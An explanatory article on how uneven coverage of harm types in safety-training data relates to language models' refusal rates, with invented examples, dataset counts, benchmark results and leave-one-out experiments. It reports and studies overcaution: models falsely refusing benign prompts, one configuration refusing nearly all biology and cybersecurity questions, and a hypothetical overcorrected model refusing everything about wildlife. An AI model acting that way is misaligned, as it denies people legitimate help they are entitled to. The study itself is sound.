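# Rebalancing safety training data across harm types and the risk of overrefusal

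## Safety tuning, harm types and the two refusal errors

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training in which developers teach it how to handle harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. A pretrained model will continue a request for a phishing email about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Further training turns the model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests.

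A model learns to refuse harmful requests largely from examples, and a developer may have many more examples for one kind of harm than for another. If the model refuses less reliably where examples are few, an obvious remedy is to give those kinds of harm more influence over training. But a model pushed harder towards refusal may also start to refuse harmless requests that sound like harmful ones.

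### How developers train refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather prompts, pair each with the answer they want, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable. For a harmful prompt, the wanted answer is a refusal. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer, training lowers the loss

$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

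which is small when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability. The total adds up $L$ over all examples, so a kind of harm with a hundred times as many examples supplies a hundred times as many terms.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which for a harmful prompt is normally the refusal. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one without a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

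Developers usually combine these methods. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with a written specification of what the model may say. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives the prompt and the specification, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers, and the developers train on the rest with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends on whether the model was right to refuse. OpenAI has since changed this stage to reward safe partial answers too, but the older method illustrates how refusal training teaches a model a boundary between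 requests to answer in full and requests not to answer at all.

### Harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy lists and defines the kinds of request, or harm types, that a developer or tester regards as harmful. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the safety benchmark of MLCommons, a non-profit association that maintains AI benchmarks. The benchmark uses twelve harm types, including violent crimes, self-harm, privacy and hate. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) arrived at the 44 harm types in *SORRY-Bench* by merging the categories of ten earlier datasets, splitting up vague headings such as "illegal activities", and manually reviewing every prompt that fitted no category.

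A taxonomy with broad harm categories can hide gaps in safety training data. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) puts both fraud and scams and the sale of prohibited wildlife under "Non-Violent Crimes". *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which describes a safety-training method with twelve categories, also groups them under one heading. A developer who counted examples under such a heading might find thousands and feel reassured, even if nearly all of them were about scams. Xie and colleagues put fraud and animal-related crimes in separate categories.

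The boundaries between harm types also differ across taxonomies. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, classes poaching and animal cruelty as violent crimes. A question about shooting an elephant and one about selling its tusks can therefore fall under different harm types.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 5,000 refusal examples for fraud and 50 for wildlife trafficking. Fraud is then a head type, with many examples, and wildlife trafficking is a tail type, with few. The figures are invented, but the direction of the imbalance is realistic. Xie and colleagues examined ten datasets, all built for testing models, and found fraud over-represented and animal-related crimes under-represented. Coverage depends on variety as well as number. Fifty prompts all about ivory cover wildlife trafficking less well than fifty that range over ivory, live parrots and rhino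 horn.

A user might make a harmful request about fraud by asking for a text message that impersonates a bank and coaxes customers into giving up their PINs. A harmful request about wildlife trafficking might come from a user who wants to know how to get ivory carvings through customs without a permit.

A benign neighbour is a harmless request that shares the topic or wording of a harmful one. For example, a shopkeeper might ask which refund scams to watch out for, or a conservation worker might paste in an online advert for a shark jaw and ask whether it is likely to involve a protected species. The second request resembles the work in *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025), which uses language models to pick out relevant adverts because a search for "shark jaw" also returns fossil teeth unrelated to trafficking. *A Chinese Dataset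 for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an easier neighbour, a harmless question about how to fight the illegal wildlife trade, alongside a harmful question whose writer claims to be a journalist.

### Unsafe compliance and false refusal

A model can fail on these requests in two ways. Unsafe compliance means answering a request that it should have refused, and false refusal means refusing one that it should have answered. Within a single harm type $k$, the two rates are

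$$U_k = \frac{\text{harmful requests of type } k \text{ answered}}{\text{harmful requests of type } k \text{ tested}}, \qquad F_k = \frac{\text{benign neighbours of type } k \text{ refused}}{\text{benign neighbours of type } k \text{ tested}}.$$

Overrefusal is the name for a pattern of frequent false refusals.

Now let a tester send the developer's model 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 benign neighbours, most of them about fraud. The results, again invented, might look like this:

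| Harm type | Harmful requests answered | Unsafe compliance | Benign neighbours refused | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 19 of 950 | 2% | 57 of 950 | 6% |
| Wildlife trafficking | 20 of 50 | 40% | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Both together | 39 of 1,000 | 3.9% | 58 of 1,000 | 5.8% |

The model helps with two in five of the trafficking requests, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would think it fairly safe. Averaging the two types' rates with equal weight gives 21%, which would at least prompt a closer look.

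The average can also hide a bad repair. If the developer overcorrects and the model now refuses everything to do with wildlife, overall unsafe compliance drops to 1.9% and overall false refusal rises from 5.8% to 10.7%. That rise may seem tolerable, but the conservation worker no longer gets any answers.

Developers still use averages over many harm types as the headline numbers in their own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. The harmless rate for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 96.34%, and most of the difference came from one area, illegal substances. Strict grading may explain part of the difference. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively,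 and in one case the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Adding the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer chat service raised the harmless rate to 99.53%, but it also raised the refusal rate on benign requests to 0.34%.

Error rates also depend on how hard the test is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws its test conversations from cases that earlier models handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An error rate of 40% on such prompts would therefore not mean that the model helps 40% of the traffickers who write to it.

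### Tests for false refusal

Ordinary requests seldom trigger false refusals, so testers need safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to measure how often models refuse wrongly. Researchers often use two collections of such prompts. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe contrasts, such as one about killing a person. OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), contains 80,000 safe prompts that models are likely to refuse, grouped into ten categories, with a harder subset of about 1,000. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

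Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe prompts in XSTest by hand and changed as little as possible to turn each into an unsafe one. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones, then kept those that a panel of three other models voted safe. Cui and colleagues consider XSTest too easy for newer models, some of which answer nearly all of its safe questions.

More recent work tends to report both errors. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives refusal rates on benign and harmful prompts for models before and after supervised and DPO training. It reports these rates with and without a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

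### Three claims to test

The idea that rare harms need special attention is not new. Meta's researchers remarked in 2023, when they introduced the Llama 2 models, that safety is inherently a long-tail problem, because the challenge comes from a small number of very specific cases. In machine learning, a long tail is a large set of classes that each have few examples, next to a handful that have many. Applied to refusal, the thought breaks down into three claims, and one can accept some of them without the others:

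1. **Coverage is uneven.** Safety data holds far more, and more varied, examples of some harm types than of others.
2. **Thin coverage causes weak refusal.** The model answers more wildlife requests than fraud requests because it saw 50 examples of the one and 5,000 of the other.
3. **Rebalancing repairs the gap at an acceptable cost in false refusals.** Rebalancing is any change to the data, the loss or the decision threshold that gives tail types more influence, for instance showing the 50 wildlife examples more often.

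Anyone with the data and a fine enough taxonomy can check the claim about coverage by counting examples. The causal claim, that gaps in coverage lead to uneven behaviour, is much harder to test. A model might learn from its fraud examples to refuse harmful requests in general, in which case 50 wildlife examples, or none, could be enough. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, found that models from several developers were less protective of some demographic groups than of others, with language aimed at disabled people as one example. The paper considers gaps in the training data the simplest explanation, but acknowledges that it cannot verify this from behaviour alone.

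The claim about repair could be true even if the causal claim is false. Five hundred new wildlife refusals add coverage, but they are also evidence to the model that its developer wants it to be strict about wildlife, and either could explain a drop in unsafe compliance. There is also reason to expect more false refusals. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model rejected toxic prompts and how often it rejected safe ones. How much false refusal is acceptable depends on who uses the model, and a customs agency would set the limit differently from a children's homework service.

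### Rival explanations of uneven refusal

Coverage has at least four competitors.

Developer policy may also explain why models differ in what they refuse. Among the more than 50 models that Xie and colleagues tested, only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Most other developers probably allowed such advice because they saw nothing wrong with the requests, not because they lacked examples. Policies also change. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's models once had to refuse anything that too closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the revised policy, the decision depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and a broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed. The same overview could count as unsafe compliance under the old policy. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also attributes differences between model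 families to choices in post-training, but those choices include the safety data, so the effects of policy and data coverage remain hard to separate.

Some harm types are also more ambiguous than others. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often constitutionally protected in the United States. Much of the trade in animals and animal products is legal with the right papers, so a question about shipping a snakeskin may or may not be innocent, and people who label such prompts will disagree. More examples with conflicting labels would not help much. A prompt's wording can also affect whether a model refuses it. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that began by asking how to light the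 charge.

Pretraining knowledge may also help explain why a model handles some harm types better than others. A model that has read a lot about bank scams may recognise a new one after very few refusal examples, but may not know that a particular tortoise is a protected species. Lack of knowledge can also raise a model's safety score, because a model that knows nothing about smuggling routes can reveal little about them. To separate the effect of pretraining knowledge from that of safety data coverage, an experimenter has to keep the pretrained model fixed and vary only the number of refusal examples.

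The last alternative explanation for a gap between harm types is error by the automatic judge, the model that decides whether an answer counts as compliance. The best judges in Xie and colleagues' tests agreed with human raters a little over 80% of the time, and Ghosh and colleagues list uncertainty in the evaluator among their benchmark's limitations. Errors spread evenly across harm types would blur the comparison between them, but errors concentrated in one type can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests about fraud and 2% of those about wildlife, but the judge mistakes one in five wildlife refusals for an answer because those refusals tend to include facts about protected species. Measured unsafe compliance for wildlife would then be about 22%. Small samples make such gaps even harder to interpret. SORRY-Bench has ten base prompts per harm type,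 so a single misjudged answer moves a type's rate by ten percentage points.

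## How unevenly datasets cover harm types and models refuse them

The companies behind the most widely used models rarely publish their refusal data, so researchers have mostly counted prompts in published tests and in training sets released by other researchers to check whether harm types are covered unevenly.

### Ten datasets of test prompts

In the broadest count, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 assign each of 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets to one of their 44 harm types, or to "Others" when it was unsure. System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes dominated. Self-harm, animal-related crimes and requests for personal identifiers such as social security numbers were scarce, and fraud prompts outnumbered self-harm prompts by about three to one. An even spread would have put about 83 prompts in each type, but after removing duplicates and weak prompts, the team could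 not find ten good ones for many types and had to write more.

Most of the ten datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, are lists of harmful instructions for testing whether a model refuses. The exception is ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots for research on detecting toxic messages. None of the ten is a set of refusal examples for training, so the audit shows that people have tested refusal unevenly, but not how many self-harm examples any model was trained on. A developer who relies on these tests gets a fairly reliable measurement of refusal for fraud but a rough one for self-harm, and could easily miss weak refusal of self-harm requests.

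A shortage of prompts about animal-related crimes does not imply a shortage of prompts about the wildlife trade, because SORRY-Bench classes that trade as an environmental crime, along with illegal logging and pollution. Its sample prompt for animal-related crimes asks for a post persuading people to feed their cats lilies, which are poisonous to them.

### Public training sets

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a dataset for preference training with 14 harm types. Its larger version has 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, about 55% of them unsafe. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists how many pairs in the training portion carry each label:

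| Harm type | Labelled pairs | Share of harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | 28.4% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 59,992 | 21.4% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 28,769 | 10.3% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 27,127 | 9.7% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 24,006 | 8.6% |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 16,724 | 6.0% |
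| Privacy violation | 14,774 | 5.3% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | 3.3% |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 6,876 | 2.5% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 3,835 | 1.4% |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 1.2% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,457 | 0.9% |
| Self-harm | 2,024 | 0.7% |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 0.6% |

An unsafe answer can be labeled with more than one harm type, and the average is about 1.7 labels. The two largest types account for half of all labels, and the five smallest account for less than 5%. Violence has 48 times as many labels as child abuse.

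This dataset, which people use for training, has a long tail of harm types. But the counts don't measure refusal examples, and they include many repeats. The dataset has 16,851 different questions and 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, which crowdworkers labelled more than three times each on average, for a total of 333,963 entries. At that rate, the 1,664 child-abuse entries come from about 500 different answers, or somewhat more if the crowdworkers disagreed about some of them. Repetition probably doesn't change the ratio between head and tail much, but the tail has fewer distinct examples than the counts suggest.

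The labels also apply to answers, not questions. Crowdworkers marked a question-answer pair as safe if the answer neutralised the risk, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation system, notes that many moderation datasets treat the harmful question itself as unsafe, and gives this difference as one reason why verdicts on BeaverTails examples can flip under another set of rules. A language model wrote the answers (Alpaca-7B in the first version of the dataset). If that model tended to refuse questions about child abuse, the dataset would have few unsafe answers of that type, however many such questions it included.

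WildGuardMix, the training data for the guard model in *WildGuard* (2024), is much more even. Its 13 named harm types range from 6,343 synthetic training prompts for social stereotypes and discrimination down to 1,482 for misinformation that causes material harm, a ratio of about four to one. Another 7,653 are in the "other harms" category. The gap is wider among adversarial prompts, which disguise the request with a trick such as an invented role. Discrimination has 3,165 of these, while copyright violations have 264, about a twelfth as many. Copyright has 1,507 plain prompts, so it is not especially rare among those. Counts that combine plain and adversarial prompts would therefore miss the guard model's possible weakness on disguised requests for copyrighted text.

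Developers can also plan coverage from the start. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) generated prompts separately for each of 19 harm types, using written guidelines and examples, and asked for minor, moderate and severe versions. The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. This method lets developers control how many prompts each harm type gets, but gives them less control over how varied the prompts are. One model, Alpaca3-70B, wrote 63.6% of the prompts and added context to lengthen short ones, so its typical phrasing probably appears in every harm type.

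Published charts can omit the rarest harm types. *Aegis2.0* (2025) presents a training set for guard models with 29,048 human-labelled examples, of which 15,012 are unsafe by majority vote. Its chart of main harm types leaves out any type that was the main harm in fewer than 150 examples. This makes the chart tidier but removes the types that a reader interested in rare harms would want to see.

Even 150 examples of a harm type may be enough to teach a model to refuse it. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on plain refusals to just 200 harmful prompts, chosen to span the categories of inappropriate content, mixed with 1,800 ordinary instructions. The model then answered none of the harmful prompts in XSTest and 1% of those in MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions. By that standard, even child abuse has enough examples in BeaverTails.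 However, neither test covers many rare types, and the same model failed to comply with 36% of XSTest's safe prompts. It may have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, which would also give it a good score on harmful requests.

### How the taxonomy changes the count

A dataset has no fixed degree of imbalance, because the ratio between its largest and smallest types depends on where the taxonomy draws its lines. WildGuardMix groups its 13 named types under four headings, so the same prompts can be counted at two levels:

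| Heading | Training prompts | Largest type | Smallest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful language | 14,420 | Stereotypes and discrimination (6,343) | Sexual content (2,156) |
| Malicious uses | 8,112 | Unethical or unsafe actions (2,420) | Cyberattacks (1,599) |
| Privacy | 7,371 | Organisations' sensitive information (3,065) | Copyright violations (1,771) |
| Misinformation | 5,566 | False or misleading information (4,084) | Material harm (1,482) |

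The largest heading has 2.6 times as many prompts as the smallest. The gap widens to 4.3 times when the prompts are divided by type, and a finer division would probably widen it again. The broad headings also cover some unexpected topics. For example, nearly a quarter of the privacy prompts are about copyright.

Much of violence's lead over other harm types in BeaverTails may come from the breadth of its label, which also covers incitement and detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force. *BeaverTails* reports a notable correlation between this type and "non-violent unethical behaviour". Advice on smuggling ivory could count as aiding and abetting, organised crime, animal abuse, or all three.

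Splitting types more finely does not solve the problem. If the developer with 5,000 fraud examples and 50 for wildlife trafficking divides the fraud examples evenly into a hundred kinds of scam, each kind has only 50, and fraud becomes a hundred tail types. Finer types also overlap more. Ji and colleagues report a trade-off between making categories detailed and keeping them separate, and in their data economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. The right level of detail depends on how far a model generalizes refusal from one kind of request to another. If examples of bank scams also teach it to refuse romance scams, it makes sense to count them together, but a developer can't tell whether they do by counting examples.

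### What ChatGPT users ask

A developer might instead weight harm types by how often users ask about them. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI report that, of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, 67.13% concern illicit activity, 13.65% hate, 9.81% sensitive information and 9.41% erotic content. These are shares of OpenAI's evaluation prompts, not of its safety training data. They are also an imperfect measure of demand, because OpenAI set out to sample safety-related prompts and its selection method will have affected the mix.

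The categories are also broad. "Illicit" ranges from shoplifting to biological weapons and would include both fraud and wildlife trafficking. "Sensitive information" covers leaks of personal data, defamation and harmful attempts at political influence. Self-harm doesn't clearly fit any of the four.

Shares like these affect averages. If $w_k$ is the share of test prompts in type $k$ and $U_k$ is the rate of unsafe compliance on that type, overall unsafe compliance is $\sum_k w_k U_k$. With OpenAI's shares, cutting unsafe compliance on illicit requests by one percentage point lowers the average as much as cutting it on erotic requests by seven points. A team trying only to improve the average would have a strong reason to concentrate on illicit activity, which already accounts for more than half the prompts.

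### Refusal by harm type in released models

In 2024 Xie and colleagues sent 56 models ten prompts for each of 44 harm types. The ranking of models is now out of date, but the results still illustrate how hard it is to explain differences between harm types by coverage. On average, the models answered only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, the lowest rates of any type, yet child abuse is the smallest type in BeaverTails. The comparison is loose, because the 56 models learned largely from other data, much of it unpublished, and some developers may have collected many examples about children. But policy and clarity can explain the low rate for child-related crimes on their own, since developers widely forbid help with child trafficking and few such requests have an innocent reading.

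The effect of policy on refusals is even clearer when the policy changes. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most requests for advice on adult content, whereas GPT-4o answered most of them. Xie and colleagues connect the shift with rules that OpenAI published in May 2024, which allow discussion of adult topics but not erotica. In line with those rules, GPT-4o refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing. Refusal rates for the two types had diverged, apparently because OpenAI intended it, though a coarse taxonomy would merge both under "sexual content".

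In a more extreme case, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations in 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, with science questions flagged as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed to an older model partway through. The added safeguards are a much more likely cause of these rates than training on an enormous number of biology refusals, since Mythos 5 is the same model without them.

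Policy can also differ within a single harm type. Anthropic allows Claude Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, where the purpose is more often to attack. A benchmark that groups both under "cybersecurity" would give an average refusal rate that hides this difference. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests, because the model's stronger cyber skills called for a wider safety margin.

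Refusal rates on one harm type can differ widely between models. On a set of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques for robustness, but these may or may not have involved more examples, and the two models surely differ in other ways. OpenAI also reports that in difficult conversations, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

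The training method can change how a model's safety varies across harm types, even when the amount of safety training stays the same. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model with the same architecture and amount of safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe partial answers. The version trained to give partial answers was noticeably safer on ambiguous requests about illicit activity and on malicious requests involving hate, but slightly less safe on openly malicious illicit requests.

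Differences in wording can also create gaps in refusal rates between harm types. When Xie and colleagues rephrased their prompts in technical terms, the share answered rose by 8 to 19 percentage points for all eight models in that test. If a benchmark's cybercrime prompts use technical language and its harassment prompts use angry slang, some of the difference in refusal rates between the two types will come from the vocabulary. SORRY-Bench guards against this by writing every basic prompt as a plain instruction, but many datasets mix styles.

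### False refusal by type

OR-Bench sorts its safe prompts by the harm type they resemble, as comparing $F_k$ across types requires. But some of these prompts are more borderline than others. *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite that includes OR-Bench, gives an example from the deception category that asks for questionable techniques to subtly influence people's decisions. Refusing this prompt counts as a false refusal, though many people would also hesitate to answer it. If one harm type has more such prompts than another, its false refusal rate will be higher even for a model that treats both types alike.

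Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested four models on XSB, a collection of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. XSB sorts the safe prompts by the reason they look dangerous. Some use violent figures of speech, others are about fictional people, and so on. The researchers judged the answers by hand. The percentages below combine full and partial refusals of safe prompts for five of the 12 prompt types:

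| Prompt type | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public facts about real people | 0% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Historical events | 0% | 0% | 48% | 20% |
| Role play | 0% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 24% | 16% | 52% | 80% |

Refusal rates vary widely between prompt types. All four models answered every request for a definition, including one about what sarin gas is made of, yet DeepSeek-Coder fully or partially refused four in five questions about things like Harry Potter's social security number. Part of that rate comes from the scoring, which counted saying that it did not know the number as a partial refusal, even though no true answer exists. Even so, DeepSeek-Coder refused 64% of these prompts outright.

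The differences between models are just as large. Averaged over all 12 types, the rate was 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that is its rate on role play.) Yuan, Nie and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL, which specialises in images, may be weaker at understanding text. It was also the strictest of the four on unsafe prompts, so a general tendency to refuse may play a part.

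XSB cannot show directly whether models falsely refuse the benign neighbours of head types more often than those of tail types, but it does show that such a comparison would need the same mix of prompt kinds for each harm type. Suppose a tester's benign neighbours for fraud were mostly definitions and those for violence mostly role play. Qwen2-VL would then appear to falsely refuse far more often on violence, and the tester might blame the large number of violence examples in its training data when the difference was due to the kinds of prompt used.

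### What ten prompts can show

Small samples add a further difficulty. Like SORRY-Bench, *BeaverTails* compares models on only ten prompts per harm type. Suppose a model refuses 8 of 10. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of prompts and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$ it runs from about 49% to 94%. The model might refuse half of such requests or nearly all of them. With 80 refusals out of 100 the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%, and with 800 out of 1,000 to between 77% and 82%.

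The more harm types a test compares, the more likely it is that some will appear to differ by chance. Suppose a model has exactly an 80% chance of refusing any prompt, whatever its harm type. If it were tested on 44 types with ten independent prompts each, it would be expected to refuse all ten prompts in about five types and no more than five in one or two others. A reader could easily mistake the first group for head types and the second for tail types, and start looking for reasons for the difference.

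Testing more models does not fully solve this problem; more prompts are needed. The 9% to 11% average for harassment comes from 560 answers to only ten prompts. If two of those prompts happened to be unusually blatant, every model would tend to refuse them, and the average would be too low for harassment in general.

Some differences in refusal rate between prompt types are almost certainly not due to chance. In XSB, Qwen2-VL refused 12 of 25 questions about historical events but none of 25 requests for definitions. The confidence intervals for those rates, roughly 30% to 67% and 0% to 13%, don't overlap.

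### Comparing training counts with refusal rates

None of these audits or system cards takes the next step of plotting refusal rates against training counts, with one point for each harm type. Xie and colleagues report refusal rates and counts for the same 44 types, but their counts come from test sets, not training data. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI know their own training counts but do not publish them.

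Guard models are a better place to start, because researchers often release the data along with the model. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a guard model's performance on each harm type in WildGuardMix, so anyone could plot those scores against the training counts above. The plot would have about 14 points, and the named types have only 31 to 81 test prompts each. It would also show how well the guard model recognises harmful prompts, which is related to but different from whether a chat model refuses them.

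For chat models, it is tempting to borrow counts from one project and refusal rates from another. Before trying out its method for making models safer, *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* measured how often two unmodified models gave unsafe answers to BeaverTails questions:

| Harm type | BeaverTails training pairs | Llama2-7B Instruct, unsafe answers | Llama3-8B, unsafe answers |
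|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,127 | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,457 | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 80.3% | 80.1% |

Both models did much better on the head type. With 150 to 200 test questions per type, a gap of about 20 points is unlikely to be chance, although repeated questions in BeaverTails make the effective sample smaller. But nothing suggests that either model learned from BeaverTails. Judging by its name, Llama3-8B may be the pretrained version, with no refusal training, in which case refusal examples cannot explain its gap. A likelier reason is that a model can often answer an offensive question without saying anything offensive, but it can hardly help with a terrorist plot without producing something harmful.

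Even with the right counts, the correlation would be hard to detect. Suppose true refusal rates average 80% across harm types, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and have a correlation of 0.6 with the suitably scaled training counts. With ten test prompts per type, sampling error would reduce the expected observed correlation to about 0.47. With 14 harm types, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A study of this size would therefore miss a fairly strong relationship more often than not.

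Even a clear correlation between coverage and refusal rates would not show that coverage was the cause. Developers probably collect more examples of the harms they most want to prevent, and they may also write stricter policies for those harms, add filters for them and test models more heavily on them. Any of these measures could raise refusal rates for the harm types with the most examples.

Developers also add examples for harm types that a model too often fails to refuse, which can pull the correlation in the opposite direction. Suppose the developer in the running example began with 50 examples each for fraud and wildlife trafficking, and found that the model refused 60% of harmful requests about fraud and 90% of those about wildlife trafficking. The developer then adds 4,950 fraud examples, and refusal on fraud rises to 85%. Fraud now has a hundred times as many examples as wildlife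 trafficking but a lower refusal rate, even though the new examples raised that rate.

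## Experiments that remove or vary a harm type in training

A researcher can train a model on refusal examples about fraud alone, then test whether it also refuses requests about wildlife trafficking. This avoids the main weakness of comparing finished models, which differ in policy, filters and data all at once. Few researchers have published such experiments, and most of them removed a harm type completely instead of varying its number of examples.

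### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment starts from one pretrained model with no refusal training. The researcher builds four training sets, each with the same ordinary instructions and 10,000 refusals. Wildlife trafficking accounts for 0, 50, 500 or 5,000 of those refusals, and the other harm types make up the rest in fixed proportions to one another. Because training runs differ by chance, the researcher trains several copies of the model on each set, then measures unsafe compliance and false refusal for wildlife trafficking.

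The total number of refusal examples has to stay fixed because extra refusals of any type may make a model stricter in general. Testing harmless requests on related topics is just as important, because a model that refused everything to do with wildlife would get a perfect score if tested only on harmful requests. The researcher would also have to search the other harm types for wildlife examples, since a prompt about poaching might be filed under animal cruelty and end up in the training set meant to have none.

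A simple ratio expresses how much a harm type $k$ borrows from the others:

$$B_k = \frac{U_k^{\text{none}} - U_k^{\text{out}}}{U_k^{\text{none}} - U_k^{\text{in}}}$$

Here $U_k^{\text{none}}$ is the unsafe compliance rate before any refusal training, $U_k^{\text{out}}$ is the rate after training without type $k$, and $U_k^{\text{in}}$ is the rate after training that includes it. If the three rates are 90%, 30% and 10%, then $B_k$ is 60/80, so training without any examples of type $k$ produces three quarters of the improvement.

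### Leaving one type out

The study closest in design used a model that answers questions about images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built a training set called VLGuard with four broad harm types: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. They fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B separately on two samples of 500 safety images, each combined with 5,000 ordinary examples. One sample was drawn from the whole set, and the other excluded privacy images. The model safety-tuned without privacy images still answered none of the test prompts with harmful privacy images.

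No model can do better than zero, so $B_k$ for privacy is 100%. But a test that a model passes perfectly without any privacy examples is too easy to show what such examples would add. LLaVA was also built on Vicuna, a language model that already refused most harmful requests, and training on images had partly undone this. Safety tuning may have restored Vicuna's refusals of privacy requests rather than extended refusals learned from other harm types to privacy.

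Zong and colleagues don't report false refusals for the two samples. After tuning on all of VLGuard with the same 5,000 ordinary examples, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that LLaVA answered fell from 91.2% to 80.8%, so some of the protection probably came from the model becoming more cautious in general.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also left out privacy when training a reference model on harmful examples of other types. The researchers used this model to choose which tokens of a new dataset a second model should learn from. The new dataset contained harmful privacy examples, yet the second model stayed much safer than one trained on the same data in the ordinary way. This is evidence that models can recognise an unfamiliar type of harmful text, which is only part of learning to refuse it.

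Harms that a model can recognise only with local knowledge are a harder test. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) separates "global" harms, which people recognise almost anywhere, from "local" ones, which depend on a particular culture. The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on global harms, local harms, or both, and tested it in six languages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained only on global harms gave harmful answers to 11.4% of local prompts, compared with 10.5% for the model trained on both. With DPO added, the rates were 10.7% and 10.6%. Training on global harms alone achieved 94% of the improvement on local harms that training on both did after supervised fine-tuning, and 99% after DPO.

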